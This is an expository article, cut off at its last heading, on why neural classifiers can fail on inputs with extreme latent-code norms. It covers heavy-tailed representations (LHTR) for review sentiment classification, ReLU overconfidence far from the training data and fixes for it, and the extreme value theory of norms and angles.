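# Classifiers on extreme inputs of a learned representation, and heavy-tailed latent codes as a remedy

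## What is a learned representation, and when is an input extreme in it?

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for product reviews, or horse or ship for photographs. Most work in two stages. The first turns the input into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and the second picks a label using only that vector. Training adjusts both stages using examples with known labels.

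Most training examples have vectors in one region of the space, but a few lie far out, where the network has had little data to fit and its labels may be unreliable. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, can help us reason about that outer region if the data have heavy tails (roughly, very large values are rare but not vanishingly so). Vectors from an ordinary network may not have heavy tails, so Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Heavy-tailed Representations, Text Polarity Classification & Data Augmentation*, trained a network to produce vectors that do, a method they named Learning a Heavy-Tailed Representation (LHTR).

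### From a review to a label

The encoder is the part of a network that maps an input to a vector, called the input's latent code, or code for short. For example, an input could be one of the reviews that Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues print, about a customer who visited the firearms section of a shop with their husband. Three employees were busy with one other customer, nobody answered the husband's question, and after another ten minutes or so the couple left and bought elsewhere.

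BERT, a language network that Google researchers published in 2018, converts this text into 768 numbers. BERT is therefore already an encoder, and its output is a code. LHTR adds a second encoder, a small network that shrinks the vector from 768 numbers to 384, then 200, then 150. A classifier turns the 150 numbers into a single number between 0 and 1. The label is positive (+1) if that number is above one half and negative (−1) otherwise. In these experiments, a label is wrong if it disagrees with the reviewer's star rating, where four or five stars count as positive and one or two as negative. The data excludes three-star reviews.

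In many networks the second stage is just a single classification layer. It multiplies the code by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result, which gives one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) writes the scores as $f = W^\top z + b$, where $z$ is the code.

### Length, direction and the extreme region

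A code $z$ is a vector with a direction and a length, given by its norm $\|z\|$. In extreme value theory, the angle of a code is the code divided by its norm, $\Theta(z) = z/\|z\|$, which keeps the direction and discards the length. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an example. The vector (0.8, 0.6) has length 1, and the angle between it and (1, 0) is about 36.9 degrees, with a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying (0.8, 0.6) by five increases its length to 5 but leaves the cosine at 0.8.

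The extreme region, $\{z : \|z\| > t\}$, is the set of codes whose norm exceeds a high threshold $t$. The bulk is the region where most training codes lie. This definition only partly determines which reviews are extreme.

How many inputs count as extreme depends on the threshold. *On Binary Classification in Extreme Regions* (Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin, 2018), the work on which LHTR builds, suggests the square root of the number of training examples as a possible default. The LHTR experiments use the top quarter. With a million training reviews, the first choice gives 1,000 extremes and the second 250,000. Neither is wrong, because "extreme" here is relative to the available data, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) notes. But a threshold of this kind always labels some inputs extreme, even when the norms vary little.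 In *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022), the norms of BERT codes for the sentences of ten datasets ran from about 7.2 to 13.3. The longest code was less than twice as long as the shortest, yet the top quarter would still count as extreme under the LHTR threshold.

Whether an input counts as extreme also depends on the norm. The code (5, 0, 0, 0) is larger than (3, 3, 3, 3) if the norm is the largest coordinate, 5 against 3, but smaller if the norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, 5 against 12. The 2018 experiments used the sum, and the LHTR experiments used the largest coordinate. For a code of 150 numbers, the sum can be up to 150 times the largest coordinate, so the choice can matter at a threshold as low as the top quarter. Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin call the choice unimportant because all norms on such a space are equivalent, meaning that each bounds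 the other up to a constant factor. That is right for a theory of what happens as the threshold goes to infinity.

The encoder probably matters most. Some encoders abolish length altogether: as Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, point out, methods such as CLIP and BGE normalise the length away before they compare two codes, while others, such as the retrieval method DPR, keep it. If every code has Euclidean length 1, no review is more extreme than another by that norm. (The largest coordinate still varies among such codes, but it then measures only how closely a code points along a single axis.)

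Encoders that keep length can differ in whether longer or shorter sentences have larger norms. Klubička and Kelleher averaged the word vectors of each sentence and found that longer sentences lay closer to the origin. The correlation between sentence length and Euclidean norm was −0.38 for GloVe, an older encoder with one fixed vector per word, and −0.10 for BERT. *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction* (2018) reported the opposite trend, with norms growing with sentence length both for codes built from short word sequences and for those of a recurrent network. This is partly because an average of vectors that point in different directions tends to shrink as their number rises, while a sum tends to grow. A long review could therefore be extreme for one encoder and ordinary for another.

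Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues show the same dependence in a toy experiment. They drew 3,000 points in the plane from a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds and labelled each point by the cloud it came from. They then picked the extremes twice, once by norm in the original plane (after putting the two coordinates on a common scale) and once by norm in LHTR's code. The first selection contained far more points of one class than of the other, while the second was more balanced.

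The norm measures a code's distance from the origin, not its distance from other codes. Trained encoders often crowd their codes into a narrow cone, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on BERT and similar networks. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.924 under the encoder DeBERTa, where 1 would mean identical directions, but only 0.111 under mpnet. A code with a small norm that points away from such a cone is far from most other codes, but it is not extreme in the sense defined above.

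### The rule that training looks for, and the best possible rule

The standard principle for choosing a classifier is empirical risk minimisation: among all the rules that the network can express, take the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. For a rule $g$ and $n$ examples, Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin write that average as

$$\hat{L}_n(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \neq g(X_i)\}.$$

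Here $X_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th example and $Y_i$ is its true label. Each term in the sum is 1 if the rule predicts the wrong label and 0 if it predicts the right one. A rule that mislabels 90 of 1,000 training reviews has an empirical risk of 0.09. The number of mistakes does not change smoothly as a network's weights change, so in practice training minimises a smooth substitute. LHTR trains its classifiers to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the true label.

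The Bayes classifier is the best rule that anybody could have. It is an ideal, available only to someone who knew for every vector $x$ the exact probability $\eta(x)$ that the label is positive:

$$g^*(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \eta(x) \geq 1/2,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Even the Bayes classifier makes errors. If 70 of every 100 reviews with a certain code are positive, it labels all 100 as positive and gets 30 wrong. Nobody knows $\eta$ for real reviews, so the Bayes classifier serves as a benchmark for measuring how much worse a trained classifier does. This benchmark depends on the representation. If the encoder has discarded the phrase that made a review negative, no classifier that sees only the code can recover it, and the Bayes classifier for those codes is worse than the one for the original text.

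### Four kinds of unusual input

"Tail", "outlier" and "out of distribution" are loose words, and it is easy to run together four situations that call for different remedies.

An input from the same source as the training data can happen to have a code with a large norm. For example, Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues list the shop review among their extreme texts, although it came from the same pool of customers as the training reviews.

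An input can come from a different distribution than the training data. The Amazon reviews in the LHTR experiments were all about video games, and a classifier trained on them might receive reviews of dentists. According to *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023), even simple shifts of this sort can lead to large drops in performance. Such foreign inputs do not necessarily have large norms. *DAVIS* (2026), a work on detecting them, reports larger feature norms for familiar inputs than for foreign ones. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, whose experiments cover 44 image networks, argue that this pattern does not hold generally. They do find that plain black or single-colour images often have small feature norms, so these images would not count as extreme by that measure even though they resemble no training photograph.

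A class can be rare even when its inputs are not extreme. *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes* (2021) considers labels that record whether a quantity, such as a river level, exceeds a very high threshold. The input may be ordinary even when the event occurs. A classifier that never predicts the event is nearly always right but useless. Image researchers also call data "long-tailed" when some classes have far fewer training examples than others, regardless of the examples' norms.

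Finally, somebody may have altered the input to deceive the model. *SPARTA* (2025) uses adversarial paraphrases, rewordings chosen to make a model fail, against systems that mark regions of an image in response to a text. An attacker selects the input on purpose, so it is no random draw from anything. Nor does tampering have to push a code outwards. In the averaged BERT codes of Klubička and Kelleher, sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, or with one word replaced by an ill-fitting one, lay nearer the origin than intact sentences. (Those edits were linguistic tests and not attacks.)

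The categories overlap, most visibly between rare classes and foreign inputs. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) examined a network trained on small photographs in which some classes, including horses and ships, were scarce. The features of those scarce classes overlapped heavily with those of foreign images, while the features of common classes such as airplanes were well separated from them. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes two resulting errors, in which systems mistake rare-class images for foreign ones and assign foreign images to common classes. A class can also be scarce only among the extremes, as in the toy experiment above. A long legal contract pasted into a review form to confuse the classifier may be foreign, deceptive and extreme at once.

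Extreme value theory, as used here, covers inputs with a large norm only if they are rare draws from the same distribution as the training data. Engelke and colleagues state that the training and test distributions coincide in their framework. Any particular input with a very large norm is improbable, but inputs at least that large are bound to occur in the long run. The theory's guarantees do not extend to inputs from other distributions, such as reviews of dentists, black images or inputs crafted by an attacker. This limits the theory's use in deployment, because the norm alone is not enough to tell whether a review is a rare draw from the training distribution or comes from a different one.

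### What extreme reviews are like

In an appendix, Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues examined what puts a review in the extreme region of LHTR's code. For both the Yelp and the Amazon reviews, they compared the norm of the code, the norm of the BERT vector it is computed from, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss of a language model predicting each next token, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. Every pair correlated positively, with p-values below $10^{-16}$. Extreme reviews therefore tend to be longer and harder to predict, and reviews with a large BERT norm tend to have a large norm in the new code too. They also looked for features of meaning or sentiment that rose with the norm and found none, in what they describe as preliminary investigations.

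With thousands of reviews, a tiny p-value shows that a correlation is not zero, but not that it is strong. The length distributions of extreme and other reviews overlap, and two reviews of equal length can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of factors that the authors say nobody yet understands. The shop review is extreme at 56 words. The link with predictability is also hard to interpret because the authors do not state whether they average the language model's loss over the tokens or add it up. If they add it up, longer texts would have higher losses just because they contain more tokens.

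"Extreme" probably doesn't mean "long" for other encoders either, even those that register length strongly. In *SPARTA*, a single coordinate of the SONAR encoder had a correlation of −0.956 with text length over 790 texts, after differences in norm had been removed from the codes. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* found that, under DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments were closer in angle to the average direction of all comments. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested an encoder on 4,410 examples and found no coordinate that clearly tracked length.

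## Why can an accurate classifier fail on extreme inputs?

A classifier that labels 95% of all reviews correctly may still mislabel a large share of the extreme ones. Extreme inputs are rare, so errors on them have little effect on the average error, and the classifier has few examples to learn from. The design of some networks also determines how they behave far from the training data. These factors don't make failure certain, and extreme inputs are sometimes easier to classify than the rest.

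### A small share of the average error

Suppose that 1% of inputs are extreme, and that a classifier mislabels 5% of the inputs in the bulk and 40% of the extreme ones. Its overall error is

$$0.99 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 5.35\%.$$

Cutting the error on extreme inputs to 10% lowers the total error by only 0.3 points, to 5.05%. Lowering the error in the bulk from 5% to 4.7% would reduce it by about as much. This is why Jalalzai and colleagues (2018) expect rules chosen by average error to perform "very poorly" in extreme regions.

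The 40% in this example is the tail risk, the probability of a wrong label given that the norm exceeds $t$. A classifier can have a low overall error and still have a high tail risk. If its overall error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by half a percentage point, and 1% of inputs are extreme, its tail risk could exceed the Bayes classifier's by as much as 0.5/0.01 = 50 percentage points.

But the rarity of extreme inputs doesn't by itself produce a bad classifier. The Bayes classifier picks the likelier label at each point separately, so it has the lowest possible error in both the bulk and the extreme region. A network with enough flexibility and data to approximate it doesn't have to give up accuracy in one region to gain it in the other. That trade-off appears when the network can't fit both regions.

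The argument also weakens as the threshold drops. With the top quarter of inputs counted as extreme, as in the LHTR experiments, the same two error rates give a total error of 13.75%. Cutting the tail risk to 10% then lowers the total by 7.5 points, which is large enough to notice.

Training minimises a smooth loss, which can give mistakes on extreme inputs more weight than the error rate does. Under the logarithmic loss, the loss from a confident mistake is roughly the gap between the two classes' scores, and this gap can be large for a long code. If the average loss is 1 for a mistake in the bulk and 10 for a mistake on an extreme input, mistakes in the bulk add 0.0495 to the overall average loss and mistakes on extreme inputs add 0.04, which is not negligible. But this extra weight only helps with extreme inputs that are in the training set.

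### Few examples to learn from

*Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026) reports that when a method learns from the $k$ most extreme training examples, the upper bound on its error typically scales as $1/\sqrt{k}$. If 1,000 of a million reviews are extreme, $1/\sqrt{k}$ is about 0.032, compared with 0.001 for the full million. Halving the bound requires four times as many extremes, which means sixteen times as many reviews if $k$ is the square root of the number of reviews. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound.

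When there are too few extremes to determine the boundary between the classes, the classifier extends the boundary it fitted elsewhere. Engelke and colleagues explain that flexible models such as neural networks make almost no assumptions about how the data arise, which helps where data are plentiful but leads to arbitrary behaviour where they are missing. In weather forecasting, one of their examples, models learned from data generalise less well to record-breaking events than physical models do.

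The shape of the extension depends on the network. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input, such a network computes a chain of straight lines. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks of twelve ReLUs to reproduce the curve $x^2$ from 5, 10, 25 or 150 points. As the number of points increased, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends used rose only from 10 to 12. More data mainly improved the placement of the bends. Where there are no data, nothing determines where a bend should go, and beyond the last bend the line continues straight.

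This matters for classification if the true boundary curves. For example, suppose points are positive if they lie above the curve $y = x^2$, and the training data end at $x = 4$. If the learned boundary continues from there in a straight line with the correct slope of 8, it reaches $y = 64$ at $x = 10$, where the true boundary is at $y = 100$. The classifier therefore labels the point (10, 80) as positive, although it is negative.

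Straight extensions are sometimes correct. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear target if the training data are diverse enough. We can't use more data from the bulk to check whether a straight extension is correct, because a straight boundary and a curved one may agree throughout that region.

### Confidence that grows with distance

ReLU networks also tend to be overconfident far from the data. A network usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this confidence tends to 1 along almost every straight line out from the origin.

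The proof is short. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and in each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. A ray from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back later, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them. From there on, the score of class $k$ at the input $\alpha x$ is

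$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the region. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ wins, its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax turns a growing lead into a probability approaching 1.

Here is a small example with one input and two classes. Let the negative class always have a score of 0 and the positive class a score of

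$$d(x) = \max(0, x) - 0.5\max(0, x-2) - 1.$$

Above $x = 2$, $d(x)$ simplifies to $0.5x$. The probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-d(x)})$, which is 73% at $x = 2$, 99.3% at $x = 10$ and 99.995% at $x = 20$. These figures would be the same even if every training example lay below $x = 3$.

For all $x$ below 0, by contrast, the score is −1 and the confidence in the negative label stays at 73%. The theorem's main condition rules out this case by requiring that no two classes have the same slope $v_k$ in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition in every outer region. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it doesn't apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

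Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the problem to more extreme inputs. If we divide the scores above by 10, confidence reaches 99.995% at $x = 200$ instead of $x = 20$.

The theorem doesn't specify how far out an input must be, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They multiplied random noise images by an increasing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), compared with 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN).

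The result is about ReLU networks, and Rocha and colleagues warn against assuming that it carries over to the smooth units of many newer networks, such as the GELU. The GELU network they measured diverged from its target on both sides, although a single GELU is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, which might suggest that the network would diverge on only one.

A single classification layer on latent codes is linear everywhere, so its scores grow steadily as a code is scaled up, even when the code is short. The effect depends on how long the codes get. From the shortest to the longest BERT code in the previous section, a lead of 2 would grow to about 3.7, ignoring constants, and the confidence would rise from 88% to 98%. If an encoder produces heavy-tailed codes, some will be many times longer than the typical one, and an ordinary classifier would be almost certain about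 nearly all of those. So heavy tails probably make overconfidence worse unless the classifier changes too.

### Attempts to lower the confidence

Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, unlike a ReLU network, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the training points, because its scores approach zero there. For ReLU networks, they propose a training scheme in which half of each batch is noise images and the loss pushes the network towards equal probabilities on them. A stronger version, called ACET, searches near each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident, and trains on that variant.

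For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ACET reduced the average confidence on such worst-case noise from 100% to 11.2% without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. Confidence on photographs from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset stayed at 76.4%. The theorem still applied, although the scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for the digit classifier. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, it stayed at 9.9.

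A second approach averages over many plausible networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single fitted value of each weight with a bell-shaped distribution. For two classes the confidence is then approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m(x)|}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, v(x)}}\right), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

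where $m(x)$ is the average lead and $v(x)$ is its variance across the plausible networks. Far out, $m$ grows in proportion to the distance and $v$ in proportion to its square, so the fraction levels off. In the example above, suppose that the lead of $0.5x$ has a standard deviation of $0.5x$ as well. The confidence at $x = 10$ falls from 99.3% to 82%, and it never exceeds about 83%.

Treating only the last layer this way is enough for the two-class theorem. In a test with two easily confused classes of CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise images multiplied by 100 fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, where 50% is a guess. The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, but the experimental results there were mostly good. With all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. On the digits, confidence was still 99.9% with the last-layer version, but it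 fell to 55.6% with a version that treats every layer and needs more computation.

The ceiling of 83% in the example is still high for a region without data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, criticised their own method for this and added another source of variance, which grows with the cube of the distance. The variance then grows faster than the lead, and the confidence falls towards an even split between the classes, though it may fall slowly. If we add a variance of $0.001x^3$ to the example, which is negligible near the data, the confidence is still 79% at $x = 100$ and drops to 56% only at $x = 10{,}000$.

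*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, fits a probability density to the codes of a ReLU encoder. It relies on a theorem from an earlier method, NatPN, which builds on the same fact that every ray eventually stays in one linear region. As an input moves out along a ray, its code grows without bound and the density at that code falls to zero, so the model can treat a low density as a lack of evidence. The theorem assumes that the density doesn't change too abruptly and that the encoder's outer regions don't collapse any direction of the code.

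In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) study a case where extreme inputs arise naturally because one of the inputs is time. They trained on brain scans and disease scores from 2005 to 2008 and predicted disease stages years later. A ReLU classifier becomes overconfident as the date moves further out. They found that using a distribution over the last layer's weights substantially improved long-term predictions, but they had only 92 test observations from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 to 2025.

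These repairs may not help at all if the classifier must always give a label. Kristiadi and colleagues show that their two-class approximation leaves the decision boundary unchanged, which they count as an advantage because it preserves accuracy. It also preserves every mistake, so a tail risk of 40% remains 40%. The lower confidence helps only if someone acts on it, for instance by sending the input to a human.

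Low confidence far from the data isn't always appropriate either, because some distant queries can be answered from the training data. Rocha and colleagues built an artificial problem from a known law, a pattern of waves around a centre. A model that had recovered the law could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Groups of ordinary networks were confidently wrong on those queries, and methods that measure distance from the data rated them the most uncertain. Reviews follow no such exact law, so this situation is probably rare in sentiment classification.

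### What a single large entry does

The LHTR experiments measure a code's size by its largest coordinate, so one huge entry is enough to make a code extreme. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data*, studied how such entries affect linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Every entry of every feature vector is an independent draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ falls as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. They compared the prediction error with the error under Gaussian (bell-shaped) features as the number $\kappa$ of training examples per feature grows.

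| | Heavy-tailed entries | Gaussian entries |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | shrinks as $\kappa^{-1/\alpha}$ | shrinks as $\kappa^{-1/2}$ |
| Probability of an error above a fixed size | shrinks as $\kappa^{-1}$ | shrinks exponentially in $\kappa$ |

With $\alpha = 1$, ten times as much data makes the typical error ten times smaller, compared with about three times smaller for Gaussian features. Large errors are still far more common than with Gaussian features. Both effects come from huge entries. A huge entry in the training data makes that feature's weight easier to estimate, because the weight's contribution stands out from the noise. But a huge entry in a new input may fall on a different feature, whose weight the model has learned less well, and it multiplies the error in that weight. An error of 0.01 in a weight shifts the prediction by only 0.01 when the entry is 1, but by 10 when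 the entry is 1,000.

When one random factor scales the whole feature vector, its entries are all large in the same examples. Even the best possible learner then has larger errors in its weights for any given amount of data, because the large values are concentrated in fewer examples. The difference fades as the amount of data grows.

These results come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, although simulations with up to 4,096 features agree closely with it. They also don't transfer directly to classification, where an error matters only if it changes the label. When one entry dominates the score, the predicted label depends on whether the model has the sign of that feature's weight right. Suppose the entry is 1,000 and the true weight is 0.02. An estimate of 0.01 shifts the score by 10 but still gives the right label, while an estimate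 of −0.01 almost certainly gives the wrong one.

The analysis also complicates the weighting argument, because rare extreme examples can be the most informative ones in the training set even if they add little to the average error.

### When the extreme region is easier

All of this shows how a classifier could fail on extreme inputs. Whether it does depends on how the classes are arranged there.

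One class may be much more common than the other among extreme inputs. For example, if the two classes are equally common overall, and a positive input exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$ and a negative one with probability $e^{-t}$, then only about 0.5% of inputs above $t = 10$ are negative. A classifier that labels all of these inputs positive is about 99.5% accurate on them. The theory that Engelke and colleagues review excludes this case by assuming that the ratio of the two classes' tail probabilities converges to a nonzero constant. The toy experiment in the previous section was closer to this case, because most of the extreme points in the original plane belonged to one class.

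The classes may also become easier to tell apart farther from the origin. Suppose that positive and negative inputs follow bell curves centred on 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and mislabels 15.9% of all inputs, but only 0.14% of those more than 3 from the origin. The true probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which tends to 1 as $x$ grows, so a ReLU network's growing confidence is correct in this case.

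The conclusion reverses if the negative class has a standard deviation of 2 and everything else stays the same. The best rule then labels an input positive only between about −0.24 and 3.57, because the negative class's wider curve is higher outside that range. About 82% of inputs above 4 are negative, and a classifier with a single boundary near 0 gets all of those wrong with high confidence. Only 0.38% of inputs are above 4, so labeling them negative would reduce the overall error by just 0.24 percentage points. A training set of 10,000 would contain about 38 such inputs, which may be enough for a flexible network to find the second boundary but would not help a classifier that can draw only one.

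Extreme inputs might also be easy because training shapes the norms of learned codes. If a linear layer without bias terms labels a code correctly with a margin of 2, doubling the code's norm lowers the logarithmic loss from 0.13 to 0.02. If the layer is wrong by the same margin, doubling the norm raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Minimising the loss therefore favours large norms for training inputs that the classifier gets right and small norms for those it gets wrong. If this pattern carries over to new inputs, a large norm would indicate an easy input. The LHTR experiments check this more directly for reviews by reporting the error rates of BERT classifiers on extreme inputs separately.

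## How does extreme value theory describe the tail of a vector?

Extreme value theory uses the largest observations in a dataset to approximate the distribution of even larger values. For a single number, the approximation has two parameters. For a vector such as a latent code, the theory separates the norm from the angle, and the angle can follow almost any distribution.

### Tails in one dimension

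A standard Pareto variable exceeds a threshold $t$ of 1 or more with probability $1/t$. Doubling the threshold therefore halves the probability, whether the threshold goes from 2 to 4 or from 1,000 to 2,000. A Gaussian variable, by contrast, exceeds two standard deviations with probability 0.023 and four with probability 0.00003, about 700 times less. The next doubling, to eight standard deviations, divides the probability by about 50 billion.

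Above a high threshold $u$, most common distributions have approximately the same form of tail, the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}, \qquad x \geq u.$$

Engelke and colleagues compare this result to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities approach a bell curve under weak conditions. The scale $\sigma$ depends on the threshold and the units. The shape parameter $\gamma$ determines how heavy the tail is:

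- If $\gamma$ is positive, the tail is heavy. The standard Pareto has $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = u$, and the formula is then exact.
- If $\gamma$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$ in the limit. The Gaussian belongs here.
- If $\gamma$ is negative, the variable has an upper bound. A number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has $\gamma = -1$.

For heavy tails, extrapolation is simple. Suppose that 1% of norms exceed 20, that the shape parameter $\gamma$ is 0.5, and that we want the norm that only one input in 100,000 exceeds. Such inputs are 1,000 times rarer than those with norms above 20, so the norm we want is about $20 \times 1{,}000^{0.5} \approx 632$. With $\gamma = 0.4$ it would be about 317, so a small error in $\gamma$ can halve the result.

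The precise condition behind "heavy tail" is regular variation. A variable $X$ is regularly varying if there is an $\alpha > 0$ such that, for every $x > 0$,

$$\frac{P(X > tx)}{P(X > t)} \to x^{-\alpha} \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The exponent $\alpha = 1/\gamma$ is the tail index. Some authors, including Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025) in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, call $\gamma$ the tail index instead. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Doubling a high threshold leaves a quarter of the exceedances if $\alpha = 2$, half if $\alpha = 1$ and 71% if $\alpha = 0.5$. A Gaussian variable fails the condition because the ratio falls to zero for every $x$ above 1.

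Regular variation only restricts the limit, and a distribution can approach it very slowly. For example, a variable that exceeds $t$ with probability $(1+\ln t)/t$ has a tail index of 1, so doubling the threshold should eventually leave half of the exceedances. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 leaves 60%, and raising it from one million to two million still leaves 52%.

### The split into norm and angle

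Now let $V$ be a vector with $d$ coordinates, and suppose for the moment that each of them is standard Pareto. The vector is regularly varying if there is a measure $\mu$ such that

$$t\,P(V \in tA) \to \mu(A) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

for every set $A$ that keeps some distance from the origin and whose boundary has measure zero. Here $tA$ is the set $A$ with every vector in it multiplied by $t$. As $t$ grows, $tA$ moves outwards and its probability falls, and the factor $t$ in front makes up for the fall. For example, if $A$ contains the vectors whose first coordinate exceeds 1, the left-hand side is $t \times 1/t = 1$ for every $t$. The measure $\mu$ is the limit measure. It isn't a probability, and it can be larger than 1.

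The limit measure is homogeneous: moving a set outwards by a factor $s$ divides its measure by $s$. This follows directly from the definition:

$$\mu(sA) = \lim_{t\to\infty} t\,P(V \in tsA) = \frac{1}{s}\lim_{t\to\infty} (ts)\,P(V \in (ts)A) = \frac{\mu(A)}{s}.$$

The split into norm and angle comes from applying this to cones. Let $B$ be a set of directions, and let $C_B$ contain all vectors with norm above 1 and angle in $B$. The angular measure of $B$ is $\Phi(B) = \mu(C_B)$. The vectors with norm above $r$ and angle in $B$ form the set $rC_B$, whose measure is $\Phi(B)/r$ by homogeneity. Dividing by $\Phi(S)$, where $S$ is the set of all directions, gives

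$$P\big(\|V\| > rt,\ \Theta(V) \in B \,\big|\, \|V\| > t\big) \to \frac{1}{r} \times \frac{\Phi(B)}{\Phi(S)} \qquad (r \geq 1).$$

One factor depends only on $r$ and the other only on $B$, so the norm and the angle are nearly independent given a large norm. The norm follows a power law, and the angle follows the angular measure. If the coordinates share a tail index $\alpha$ other than 1, the first factor becomes $r^{-\alpha}$. Wan and Davis (2017) use this more general version to define regular variation for vectors in *Threshold Selection for Multivariate Heavy-Tailed Data*.

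This independence makes extrapolation possible. Far enough into the tail, codes with a norm near 10,000 have the same distribution of directions as codes with a norm near 100, so we can learn about the rarer codes from the more common ones. A classifier that uses only the angle relies on this. Clémençon and Sabourin note that working with angles removes only one dimension, but extreme points are most spread out in that dimension. The angles lie in a bounded set.

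The angular measure is much harder to estimate than a tail index, because no short list of parameters describes it. Apart from one constraint per coordinate, which comes from the Pareto scale, it can be any distribution over directions. It also describes which groups of coordinates become large together, and $d$ coordinates have about $2^d$ possible groups, or roughly $10^{45}$ for the 150 coordinates of an LHTR code. According to *Feature Clustering for Support Identification in Extreme Regions* (Jalalzai and Leluc, 2020), most models of multivariate extremes were built for problems of moderate size, for instance with ten coordinates or fewer.

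### The probability of a region without data

Suppose we have 10,000 vectors with two standard Pareto coordinates, and we want the probability that the first coordinate exceeds 10,000 while the second exceeds 5,000. None of them lies in that region, so counting gives an estimate of zero.

Dividing both thresholds by 100 gives a nearer region, where the first coordinate exceeds 100 and the second exceeds 50. If 60 vectors lie there, the region's estimated probability is 0.006. By homogeneity, the farther region is 100 times less likely, so its probability is about 0.00006, or one in 17,000.

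The count of 60 has a random error of about 8, and the result has the same relative error. A more serious risk is that the limit doesn't yet hold in the nearer region. If the two coordinates were independent, the nearer region would have probability $1/100 \times 1/50 = 0.0002$ and the farther one $1/10{,}000 \times 1/5{,}000$, which is 10,000 times less rather than 100 times less. We could recognise independence from the count, since we would expect only two vectors in the nearer region instead of 60, but weaker forms of dependence are harder to recognise.

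### Putting the coordinates on a common scale

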